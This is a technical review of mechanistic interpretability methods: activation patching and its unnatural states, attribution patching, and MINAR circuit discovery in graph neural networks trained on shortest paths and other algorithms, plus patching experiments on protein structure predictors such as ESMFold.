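Activation patching leaves the input graph intact, but it can still produce internal states that the network doesn't normally produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's states for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin. They prove that some pair of states will cause this problem unless the states fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In real language models, they found that three kinds of intervention each produced states that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from one another.

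Some of these differences are harmless, depending on the claim being tested. If $\psi$ is the rest of the computation and $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for every natural state $x$, then adding the vector $v$ to a natural state cannot lead to a wrong conclusion about the overall result. It can still change the intermediate steps inside $\psi$ and lead to wrong conclusions about those.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural states but become active after the intervention. Their example has three units that output zero unless their input is positive. A positive total means class A. The experimenter takes the average difference between the A states and the B states and adds it to each B state:

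| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both altered states as A, so the intervention appears to have found what separates the classes. But the first state reaches that result through unit 3, which no natural state activates. An extension of the example shows another danger, that an intervention can change the network's behavior in a way that appears only when the context shifts. When the context value is between 0.75 and 1, the network classifies the same altered state as C, which it would not do for any natural state in that context.

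Moving an altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the unnatural part caused the effect. But the nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two A states, whose total is 0, so the network does not assign it to class A.

Their proposed correction changes the intervention and leaves the network alone. The correction applies to methods that learn an alignment map before swapping. While training this map, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each patched state $\hat h$ towards a target $h^{*}$, the average of natural states that have the values the patched state is supposed to have:

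$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat h - h^{*} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^{*})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. A variant for a small synthetic network reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of swaps still gave the expected answer. Maps trained with the variant also worked better on classes left out of their training. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller difference does not rule out active hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

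#### Node states and messages

None of these experiments used a GNN, but the argument about coordinates applies to any vector, including a node state or message in which only selected numbers are swapped. Copying a whole state avoids that problem because the donor run produced the entire vector, but that vector may not fit its new neighbourhood. When the centre of a three-leaf star received the state of a five-leaf centre, its next value was 12, which neither graph gives without the patch. An experimenter should therefore compare a patched state with natural states of nodes that have the same degree, and repeat the comparison one layer later.

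Aggregation makes harmless changes easy to find. If the receiving node sums its messages, raising one by 3 and lowering another by 3 doesn't affect it because the total stays the same, but the change would invalidate any claim about which neighbour mattered. If the node takes the minimum, changes can also be dormant, because raising a message that isn't the smallest has no effect until the experimenter removes the smaller message that masks it.

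The check for hidden pathways should carry over directly to graph neural networks. The experimenter records which units become active at each node after a patch and looks for any that stay inactive on natural graphs. Every node has the same units, so even a modest set of graphs provides many natural states for comparison. However, a unit that is normally active at a hub may never be active at a leaf.

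The penalty is harder to transfer because it adjusts a learned map, and swapping whole node states doesn't involve one. When an intervention does use a learned map, the experimenter must decide which nodes to average for the target. For a shortest-path network, these might be nodes in the same layer with the same degree and distance from the source, but their average could still be unnatural, like the midpoint of the two A states. A network trained on a known algorithm would be good for testing this.

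## Finding the weights that compute shortest paths in a trained network

Most of the interventions described so far act on particular nodes, messages or edges of an input graph. MINAR, an automated circuit discovery method for GNNs developed by He et al., instead searches for the weights that carry out a computation on every graph. Its main test case is a network trained to compute shortest paths, for which theory predicts the size of the smallest possible circuit.

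In MINAR, a connection is a single weight that joins two neurons. MINAR scores every connection, assembles high-scoring ones into a circuit, and tests the circuit by running it alone and by removing it from the network.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Exact patching requires a separate run for every connection. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated patching for language models with an algorithm called ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). ACDC works backwards from the output and discards a connection if replacing its value with the donor run's value makes little difference to the output. For the year-completion task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

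Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by using a gradient, the rate at which an output measure $L$ changes when an internal value changes slightly. If a connection carries the value $z$ in the base run and $z'$ in the donor run, the estimate is

$$L(z') - L(z) \approx (z' - z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

with the gradient taken in the base run. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain. One run on each input provides all the values, and one backward pass provides all the gradients, so three passes are enough to score every connection.

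The estimate is good if $L$ changes at a constant rate between $z$ and $z'$, which is often not the case when the network takes a minimum. In the two-step shortest-path example, t receives 8 from a and 6 from b and takes the minimum, so t = 6. The gradient of t is 1 with respect to the message from b and 0 with respect to the message from a.

| Message replaced | True change in t | Gradient estimate |
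|---|---|---|
| b→t, from 6 to 5 | −1 | −1 |
| a→t, from 8 to 0 | −6 | 0 |
| b→t, from 6 to 1000 | 2 | 994 |

In the second row, the estimate misses the effect entirely because small changes to the message from a do not change t. In the third row, it is calculated as if t kept rising with the message from b, but t stops at 8, the value available through a.

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patches in a small language model and found that the two correlated fairly weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$). Ranking connections by the estimates still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, on average across three tasks. They suggest using the estimates to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

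Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the problem of flat gradients with integrated gradients. They move the input in $m$ steps from the donor input $x'$ to the base input $x$ and average the gradients:

$$(z' - z)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\bigg|_{\,x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

They used 5 steps, and He and colleagues used 20. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this version generally performs best among automated methods on a common benchmark for language models.

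If only one message moves, averaging the gradients over fine enough steps gives the exact change in all three rows of the table. Coarse steps can give a large error. When the message from b moves from 1000 back to 6 in 20 steps, the gradient is 1 at the last point and 0 at the other 19, so the estimate is 994/20 = 49.7 instead of 2. With 1,000 steps, the estimate is 2.98. Moving the whole input changes all the messages together, so even very fine steps do not guarantee the right effect for a single message.

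### One score for each connection

Each connection of a GNN receives one estimate per node of the graph. He and colleagues average these estimates, using a donor input that keeps the graph and changes only its node and edge features. Their score for the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \left|\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{(G,G')}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\,\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial \psi_j}\,\right|$$

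Here $z_i^{\,v}$ is the value of neuron $i$ at node $v$, $\psi_j$ is the receiving neuron, and $L_v$ measures the difference between the network's outputs at $v$ on the base graph $G$ and the donor graph $G'$. The sums run over the nodes $V$ and the pairs of graphs in $\mathcal{G}$.

The printed formula seems to omit the weight of the connection. A change in neuron $i$ changes the input to neuron $j$ by that amount times the weight, so a gradient estimate of patching the connection has to include the weight. Without it, a connection with weight 0 could score as highly as one with weight 1.

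A second difficulty is that the formula takes the absolute value only after averaging. Suppose connection X has an estimated effect of +1 at one node and −1 at another, while connection Y has +0.1 at both:

| | First node | Second node | Absolute value after averaging | Absolute value before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

MINAR ranks Y above X, although X has ten times the effect at each node, because X's effects cancel in the average over nodes. Effects on different graphs can cancel in the same way. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reduces this risk by taking the absolute value before averaging over pairs of inputs. Syed and colleagues do the same. MINAR would have to take the absolute value before averaging over nodes as well.

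Cancellation can also happen within a single estimate. Kramár and colleagues found that when a neuron affects the output both directly and through later neurons, and the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimate far too small. They recommend checking the highest-scoring components with exact patches. He and colleagues compare attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version with two simpler scores, the size of the weight and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. They do not include exact patching, although their network should be small enough to make it practical.

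#### The donor input

For the shortest-path task, He and colleagues create the donor input by swapping the starting values, so that the source has 1000 and every other node has 0, and setting every edge weight to 0. On this input, one step of the Bellman–Ford rule gives 0 at every node, whatever the shape of the graph. From the second layer on, a neuron that carries the distance therefore has a donor value near 0, so patching it is close to zero ablation.

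The result can depend on the choice of donor input. Conmy et al. tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms. ACDC did poorly when the replacement values came from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they were zeros. For the shortest-path network, He et al. report only one kind of corruption, so it is unclear how much their scores depend on that choice.

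### Building a circuit from complete paths

Keeping the highest-scoring connections can leave fragments that do not join the input to the output. MINAR avoids this by adding whole paths:

1. Take the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
2. Among all paths from an input neuron to an output neuron that use this connection, find the one with the highest total score.
3. Add the whole path to the circuit.
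4. Repeat until the circuit contains $K$ chosen connections and the paths through them.

The neurons form a directed graph without cycles, so a standard longest-path algorithm finds each path in time proportional to the size of the network.

This procedure keeps components that work one after another, but it can miss components that work side by side, because attribution patching scores each connection separately. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reports that attribution methods discard some cooperating attention heads on the name-completion task when the circuit has to be very small. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Lampert and colleagues (2026) handle interactions differently, by training a GNN on the computation graphs of transformers to predict which connections belong to a circuit. They use the GNN to find circuits in transformers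 rather than looking for circuits within the GNN.

### Ten connections out of 18,240

The shortest-path network has two layers with minimum aggregation. Each node starts with one number, has eight after the first layer and ends with one. Each layer contains two small networks with 64 hidden neurons, one that computes messages and one that updates the node's state. This gives 8,896 connections in the first layer and 9,344 in the second.

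He and colleagues trained the network on graphs of up to 6 nodes and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes. They used Nerem and colleagues' training setup, whose main feature is a penalty on the sizes of the weights that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. In Nerem and colleagues' experiments, this penalty reduced the test error from 0.288 to 0.006.

Nerem and colleagues also proved how few weights are enough. If $m$ is the number of layers in each small network, $L$ the number of GNN layers and $K$ the number of Bellman–Ford steps, an exact solution needs at least $mL + mK + K$ nonzero weights. Here all three are 2, which gives 10:

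- One path of eight connections carries the distance from input to output, with two connections in each of the four small networks.
- One further connection in each GNN layer brings in the edge weight.

In the sparse solution, the first layer can multiply distances by any positive number as long as the second layer divides by the same number, so the hidden distances may not be in the original units. If the number is 0.5 in the four-node example, then after the first layer a holds 1 instead of 2, b holds 2.5 instead of 5, and t holds 500 instead of 1000. The second layer doubles these values and adds the edge weights, so t = min(1000, 2 + 6, 5 + 1) = 6, as before. An experimenter who wants to give b a distance of 1 by hand must therefore insert 0.5, while values copied from a donor run of the same network are already in the right units.

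MINAR found a circuit of exactly ten connections:

| Connections in use | Number | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Everything except the circuit | 18,230 | 21,871 |

The circuit is sufficient, and slightly more accurate than the full network. It is also necessary, although the last figure exaggerates the damage.

#### The test loss

The loss divides the true distance by the network's output:

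$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{G}\ \sum_{v}\left|1 - \frac{y_v}{\Phi_v(G)}\right|$$

Here $y_v$ is the true distance, $\Phi_v(G)$ is the output, and the inner sum covers nodes within two steps of the source. If the true distance is 4, an output of 5 gives an error of 0.2, an output of 0.01 gives 399, and an output of 0.001 gives 3,999. The last two outputs are equally useless, but their errors differ by a factor of ten.

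The formula also sums the errors within a graph instead of averaging them. In a graph with 100 nodes near the source, the loss would be 21,871 if every output were about 1/220 of the true distance. A loss this large suggests that the network outputs values close to zero without its circuit. The ordinary absolute error would measure the failure on a more meaningful scale.

The source's true distance is 0, so any nonzero output there adds exactly 1 to the loss, and an output of 0 makes the fraction undefined. The reported losses are well below 1, so the calculation must have left the source out or handled it separately.

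#### What the match with theory tests

Ranking connections by the size of their weights also finds the ten-connection circuit. This score uses no donor run, gradient or intervention. It works because the penalty had already pushed almost all the other weights close to zero. The experiment is good evidence that the network learned the Bellman–Ford rule with the fewest possible weights, but it does not show that attribution patching is better than inspecting the weights. Only the gradient with respect to the weight missed the optimal circuit, needing 12 connections.

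Four more training runs from different starting weights produced circuits that work the same way but use different neurons. The hidden neurons within a layer have no fixed order, so experimenters have to compare circuits by what they compute.

A variant of the experiment gives a more interesting circuit. In the main experiment each node counts as its own neighbour, so the aggregation compares its old distance with the new candidates. He and colleagues also trained a network without these self-loops, which had to learn the comparison in its update function. MINAR found 17 connections, which include an approximate version of the identity

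$$\min(x_{\text{nbr}}, x_{\text{self}}) = x_{\text{nbr}} - \max(0,\ x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}})$$

where $x_{\text{nbr}}$ is the best value from a neighbour and $x_{\text{self}}$ is the node's own value. If these are 5 and 3, the result is 5 − 2 = 3. If they are 3 and 5, it is 3 − 0 = 3. The learned weights on the two values are 0.5905 and −0.6102, so the correction begins only when the neighbour's value is more than about 3.3% larger than the node's own.

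### How the circuit shrinks during training

The full shortest-path network was already accurate after about 1,000 passes through the training data. At that point MINAR found a sufficient circuit of 73 connections. After 2,000 passes it found one with 31, and by 3,000 the final ten connections were enough. The two larger circuits were about as accurate as the full network, with losses of 0.0578 and 0.0565.

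He and colleagues argue that the extra connections were part of the working solution, which the penalty later compressed, and not leftovers from an earlier, worse one. If they had been leftovers, the final ten connections would have worked on their own from the start, but they did not until about pass 3,000. The network without self-loops behaved similarly. It had 20 connections after 10,000 passes, and its final 17 did not work alone until about pass 18,000.

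The counts for the earlier stages are upper limits, because MINAR does not guarantee the smallest sufficient circuit and theory predicts the number of connections only for a network that has nearly minimised its training loss. A different search might have found fewer than 73 connections after 1,000 passes.

### Reachability read off the distance

He and colleagues trained a second network to predict each node's distance from the source and whether the node can be reached within two steps. The standard way to determine reachability is breadth-first search, which spreads a mark from the source to its neighbours and then to theirs. The network received a separate input feature for the reachability task, set to 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere.

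The full network classified every test node correctly. MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432, almost identical to the shortest-path circuit. On its own it gave a distance loss of 0.0499, compared with 0.0519 for the full network, and classified 98.3% of nodes correctly. The circuit does not perform a separate search. It computes the reachability answer as

$$\text{reachability score} = 2.6463 - 0.2927\,h$$

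where $h$ is a hidden neuron that represents the distance. A positive score means that the node is reachable, so the network calls a node reachable if $h$ is below about 9.04. Unreached nodes still hold a value near 1000, which puts them far above this threshold.

This is shortcut learning, in which a network gets the right answers by an unintended rule. Tests on the original graphs did not expose the shortcut, but we can use the formula to predict when the network should fail. Suppose $h$ equals the distance. In the four-node example, t has a two-step distance of 6 and a score of 0.89, so the network classifies it as reachable. If every edge weight were ten times as large, the distance would be 60 and the score −14.9, so the network would classify t as unreachable. The real scale of $h$ may differ, but an experimenter could find the failure by gradually increasing the edge weights, which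 should not affect reachability.

When the circuit is removed, $h$ is 0 and the formula gives every node a score of 2.6463, so the network should classify all of them as reachable. It did, and its accuracy was still 82.0% because that is the share of test nodes that are reachable. The damage looks mild if judged by accuracy alone, but the distance loss of about 58,000 makes it look enormous, for the reason given above.

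### Seven tasks in one network

A 2025 version of the paper covered only these two networks. The 2026 version adds a harder case, a GNN trained on seven graph algorithms at once. Each task has its own input and output layers, but all seven share a two-layer GNN that is applied repeatedly and has maximum aggregation and 99,712 connections. The training graphs had up to 16 nodes. For circuit discovery, He and colleagues set all the input features to zero. In every task, these features include a position between 0 and 1 for each node, and the second column lists the others.

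| Task | Other inputs set to zero | Accuracy on 16 nodes | Accuracy on 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Source | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | Source | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | Source, edge weights | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest paths) | Source, edge weights | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Prim (minimum spanning tree) | Source, edge weights | 81.2% | 48.2% |
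| Articulation points | None | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges | None | 78.7% | 88.2% |

A minimum spanning tree joins all the nodes with the lowest total edge weight. An articulation point is a node whose removal would disconnect the graph, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would do the same.

Because the network's accuracy is so uneven, a circuit can only explain what the network does, which is sometimes not the named algorithm. On graphs of 80 nodes, for example, the network gets most depth-first search answers wrong.

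#### The printed fidelity formulas

He and colleagues judge these circuits by necessity and sufficiency. Write $\Phi^{\setminus C}$ for the network without circuit $C$ and $\Phi^{C}$ for the circuit alone. The paper prints the two scores as

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v \ne \Phi_v^{\setminus C}\}, \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v \ne \Phi_v^{C}\}$$

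Suppose removing the circuit changes the answer at 80 of 100 nodes, and the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network at 10 of the 100. This is a good circuit by both tests, but the printed formulas give $\text{Fid}^{+} = 0.2$ and $\text{Fid}^{-} = 0.9$. According to a caption in the same paper, a high $\text{Fid}^{+}$ means the circuit is necessary and a low $\text{Fid}^{-}$ means it is sufficient. Under that convention, which is the usual one and is also used in *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024), the values should be $\text{Fid}^{+} = 0.8$ and $\text{Fid}^{-} = 0.1$.

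The "not equal" signs should therefore be "equal" signs. The code in PyTorch Geometric subtracts the share of equal predictions from 1, which gives the intended values. Anyone who copies the printed formulas will also get the wrong combined score, which the paper defines as the harmonic mean of $\text{Fid}^{+}$ and $1 - \text{Fid}^{-}$. In the example, this score is 0.85 with the corrected signs and 0.13 with the printed ones. The caption suggests that the plotted results use the correct version.

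#### Results and the choice of test

The three gradient-based methods had better combined scores than weight size on most tasks. This is better evidence for these methods than the shortest-path experiment, since the network here is less sparse and its weights do not depend on the task. The simplest of the three, the gradient with respect to the weight, often did best.

Running a circuit alone here means setting all the other weights to zero. In a denser network, this can lower the circuit's score much more than replacing the other values with those from a donor run. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a neuron-level circuit that kept 70% of the units in the language model Llama 3.2 1B scored a perfect 1.00 when the other units took donor values, but 0.24 when they were set to zero. A poor score for a MINAR circuit could therefore result from the zeroing as well as from missing connections.

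#### Overlap between tasks

To see whether related tasks use the same weights, He and colleagues compared circuits that each contained less than 1% of the connections. They measured overlap as the total absolute weight of the connections two circuits share, divided by the total absolute weight of the connections in at least one of them. If two circuits share connections with weights of 3 and 1, and each has one other connection with a weight of 1, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

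The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. This makes sense because the first three algorithms use edge weights, and the standard methods for finding articulation points and bridges use depth-first search. The paper suggests that shared circuits may explain why training on related tasks together can improve performance on each.

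The donor inputs may also explain the overlap. The three tasks in the first group are the only ones whose corruption removes the source, the positions and the edge weights. For both articulation points and bridges, the corruption removes only the node positions. Circuits found by removing the same inputs may overlap because they contain the connections that read those inputs. Using the same corruption for every task would help to separate the two explanations.

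A more direct test would be to remove the circuit for one task and measure performance on the others. If Dijkstra and Prim share a mechanism, removing Dijkstra's circuit should harm Prim more than it harms breadth-first search. Hanna and colleagues found that two circuits in a language model can overlap heavily without reproducing the model's behaviour equally well, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

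#### Tasks that depend only on structure

Articulation points and bridges show the main limit of corrupting only features. The correct answer depends on which nodes are joined, and the donor graph has exactly the same edges, so removing the node positions does not change the answer.

If a network ignored the node positions and solved the task perfectly from the graph structure, its values would be the same in both runs, so every attribution score would be zero, even for the connections that compute the answer. For these tasks, MINAR therefore finds the part of the network that responds to node positions, which may have little to do with finding articulation points.

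He and colleagues partly grant this, noting that one could change the structure instead, particularly for these two tasks. A small change can keep the nodes matched. In a path a–b–c, the node b is an articulation point, and adding an edge between a and c makes b an ordinary node without adding or removing any nodes. Only the messages between a and c lack a counterpart in the original graph, so the experimenter would have to choose a baseline for them.

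### Which nodes and edges carried the information

A circuit in shared weights is the same for every node. In the four-node example, the same ten connections compute both the 8 that t receives from a and the 6 that it receives from b. The circuit shows how the network adds edge weights and compares routes, but not that t's shortest path runs through b.

An experimenter can also estimate the importance of graph edges with gradients. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) gives every edge a weight $\omega$, equal to 1 in the original graph, and calculates the gradient of the output with respect to it. Removing the edge corresponds to $\omega = 0$, so the gradient equals the effect of removal if the output is linear in $\omega$.

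They prove that this holds in a linear GNN if each edge has a separate weight in every layer. Removing several edges from one layer then changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. It may fail if an edge has the same weight in all layers. Suppose a value of 1 travels from u to v in the first layer and back to u in the second, with the same weight in both directions. It contributes $\omega^2$ to the output. At $\omega = 1$, removing the edge lowers the output by 1, but the gradient is 2.

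Trained networks are not linear, so He, Rafiey and colleagues checked how steady the gradients are as edge weights are lowered from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. They tested three architectures with one to five layers on eight datasets. Only a small percentage of edge gradients changed sign when the network classified nodes, but almost all did when it classified whole graphs. For graph classification, the gradient on the intact graph can therefore be a poor guide even to whether removing an edge would raise or lower the output.

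MINAR applies a longest-path search to the connections between neurons. He, Rafiey and colleagues also apply one to the messages between nodes, and they tested it on a four-layer GNN that predicts how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one. For nodes with a single correct infection path, the search recovered that path 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an earlier method that averages over neurons.

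That network sums its messages. In a network that takes the minimum instead, the gradient at each node passes only through the smallest message. In the four-node example, it would trace the correct two-step route from t to b to s, but the alternative route through node a would score zero. Finding that alternative still requires cutting the message from b and checking whether t then uses the message from a.

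## Swapping residue and pair states between proteins

MINAR's donor runs kept the graph fixed, so each node corresponded to itself. Proteins allow swaps between two different inputs because the order of their residues shows which nodes correspond.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Amino acids in the chain are called residues. In an alpha helix, the chain coils like a spring. In a beta hairpin, two straight strands run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a tight turn. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find where three AI structure predictors, ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, determine which of these shapes to predict.

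### A network with a state for every pair

ESMFold has three parts. ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, turns a protein chain into one vector per residue. A folding trunk of 48 blocks refines these vectors, and a structure module converts the result into coordinates. The experiments mainly concern the trunk, which holds a residue state $s_i$ for each residue and a pair state $z_{ij}$ for each pair of residues.

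The trunk resembles a message-passing network on a complete graph, in which every residue is a node joined to every other. In the basic layer equation, edge features stay fixed and the network recomputes messages in every layer, whereas the trunk's pair states persist from block to block and each block adds to them. Replacing a pair state is therefore like writing a message that all later blocks can read until something overwrites it.

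Two pathways connect the two kinds of state. The residue-to-pair pathway, which the paper calls seq2pair, adds to each pair state a vector built from

$$\phi_{ij} = \big[\,u_i \odot v_j\ ;\ u_i - v_j\,\big]$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are learned linear projections of the two residue states, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the semicolon joins the two results into one vector. Suppose one entry of $u$ and $v$ held a residue's electric charge:

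| Charges of the two residues | Product | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |

The product shows whether the charges are alike or opposite, which neither residue state contains on its own.

The pair-to-residue pathway, pair2seq, converts each pair state into a number $\beta(z_{ij})$ and adds it to the attention score that residue $i$ gives residue $j$:

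$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \beta(z_{ij})$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ computed from the residue states. A larger $\beta$ makes residue $i$ take in more from $j$ and, because of the softmax, less from all other residues.

Pair states also update one another through triangular updates, which change $z_{ij}$ using the pairs that $i$ and $j$ form with a third residue $k$. This suits a network that predicts distances, since two residues that are both close to $k$ cannot be far apart.

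OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold2, and Boltz-1, whose design follows AlphaFold 3, also have residue and pair states, but they take a set of aligned related sequences as input. In Boltz-1, residue states update pair states only in an early module that Lu and colleagues count as blocks 0 to 3. After that, pair states still update residue states, but not the reverse.

#### The chain supplies the matching

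Because attention connects every residue to every other, no distance in the graph guarantees that a swap will have no effect. But the order of the chain is part of the input. In ESMFold, each pair state starts as an encoding of its two residues' separation along the chain, so a residue's position carries information that an ordinary node index does not.

A node matching $\mu$ also determines which pair states correspond:

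$$z_{ij}(\text{base}) \leftarrow z_{\mu(i)\mu(j)}(\text{donor})$$

The experiments swap regions of 15 to 20 residues. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) align the two regions at their loops, as they explain in *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, the project page for an earlier version of the study. Matching a short region avoids the problem that one insertion shifts the number of every later residue, but it still requires judging that the turn between two strands plays the same role as the turn between two helices.

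### Turning helices into hairpins and back

Lu and colleagues chose 200 base proteins and drew donors from about 130,000 regions containing a helix or a hairpin. They sampled ten donors for each motif in a base protein, which gave about 10,000 trials. In each trial, they patched the residue and pair states of the donor's motif into the base protein's motif. They then checked whether the patched region had the donor's shape using DSSP, a standard program that identifies helices and strands from coordinates.

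When the researchers replaced both the residue and pair states in all 48 blocks, about 40% of the trials produced the donor's motif. They then repeated these roughly 4,000 successful trials, replacing only one kind of state in one block.

Residue patches worked in blocks 0 to 7. Their success rate peaked at around 40% at block 0, then fell sharply. Pair patches began to work around block 25 and were most effective near block 35 in ESMFold and OpenFold. Boltz-1 also showed the shift from residue states to pair states.

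The two figures of 40% have different denominators:

| Cases | Number |
|---|---|
| All patching trials | about 10,000 |
| Full patch produced the donor's motif | about 4,000 |
| Residue patch at block 0 alone produced it | about 40% of the 4,000, or 1,600 |
| Successful block 0 patches used to study the pathways in ESMFold | 400 |

A residue patch at block 0 is thus known to work in about 16% of all trials, not 40%. Excluding trials where the full patch fails makes sense for locating a computation, because a single-block failure in those trials is little evidence about that block. But the single-block rates then apply only to trials where the full patch works.

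The earlier version of the study reported the two directions separately for ESMFold:

| Direction | Best residue patch | Best pair patch |
|---|---|---|
| Hairpin states into a helix | about 40%, block 0 | about 20%, by block 35 |
| Helix states into a hairpin | about 70%, block 0 | about 33%, blocks 28 to 32 |

Patching produced helices at a higher rate than hairpins, but this could be due to either the network or the more lenient criterion for helices. A new helix counted if at least half the patched region was helical, whereas a hairpin needed two neighbouring strands running in opposite directions, joined by a loop of at most five residues.

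The two stages occur in the same order in both directions, which is good evidence that the order is not specific to making hairpins. The null results need more care, because late residue patches fail even though the residue states still encode charge in late blocks. By then, the charge information no longer determines the shape.

Early pair patches can also fail because ESMFold's pair states contain only positional information at the start of the trunk. If the two regions match residue by residue, the donor's initial pair states equal the base protein's, so swapping them has no effect, just as swapping the states of two nodes of the same colour has no effect in an ordinary GNN.

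### Following the donor's information into the pair states

To see how a residue patch comes to affect the pair states, Lu and colleagues measured how far those states move from the base run towards the donor run:

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}},\ z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{base}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product. This interpolation coefficient is the vector counterpart of the normalised effect used for activation patching. It is 0 when the patched state equals the base state and 1 when it equals the donor state. If the base state is (0, 0), the donor state is (4, 0) and the patched state is (3, 0), then $\alpha$ = 12/16 = 0.75.

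The coefficient ignores movement in any other direction. A patched state of (4, 5) has $\alpha$ = 16/16 = 1, although it lies 5 units from the donor state and could be unlike anything the network normally produces. A high value therefore shows that the state has moved in the donor's direction, but checking whether it has reached the donor state also requires measuring the distance between them.

After a residue patch at block 0 in ESMFold, the pair states became donor-like within about ten blocks and then changed slowly. Freezing the residue-to-pair pathway in blocks 0 to 10 prevented this shift. Pair states patched directly at block 0 drifted back towards the base run, because the base protein's residue states were still writing to them.

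Freezing the pathway is a message intervention that works like the clamping test in the shortest-path example. The donor's residue states are in place, but their messages to the pair states no longer carry the change.

The architecture partly guarantees this result, because residue states have no other direct route to the pair states. Freezing the pathway in every block would therefore have to stop the shift. The timing is the informative part, because the donor's information did not get through even though the pathway was open again from block 11 onwards.

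#### Removing a pathway and looking for the hairpin

A further test removed the residue-to-pair pathway for 15 consecutive blocks after a residue patch at block 0. Hairpins almost disappeared from the final structure when the removal began between blocks 0 and 7, but returned fully when it began after block 12. Removing the pair-to-residue pathway in early blocks had little effect.

Lu and colleagues treat this last result as a control showing that the loss of hairpins is not a general reaction to damage. The control is fairly weak because the pair-to-residue pathway contributes little in early blocks, so removing it has little effect. Removing the residue-to-pair pathway for 15 blocks also cuts the pair states off from information about the rest of the protein, so the network might fail to fold anything properly. One could test this by checking whether an unpatched helix still forms after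 the same removal.

OpenFold and Boltz-1 gave the same pattern, but in Boltz-1 the early window follows from the design, since residue states cannot write to pair states after block 3. Boltz-1's agreement with ESMFold is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than OpenFold's, because OpenFold keeps this pathway open in every block.

The researchers also measured the size of each pathway's updates. Residue-to-pair updates are largest in the first ten blocks, while pair-to-residue updates rise sharply in late blocks. Each curve is scaled to its own pathway, so the curves show where each pathway's updates peak but not which pathway's updates are larger. The size of an update is also a poor guide to its importance, as with the low-gate messages in GraphMask's semantic role labelling network.

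#### An effect that contributes little to the outcome

The earlier version of the study shows that a patch can have a large internal effect that matters little for the output. The researchers measured attention in 200 successful pair patches at block 27, looking at residues that touch in only one of the two structures. Attention rose by up to 400% between residues that touch only in the donor structure and fell between those that touch only in the base structure.

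Removing the pair-to-residue pathway after the patch reduced hairpin formation by only 10% to 20%, which suggests that the hairpin does not form mainly because the residues now attend to their new partners.

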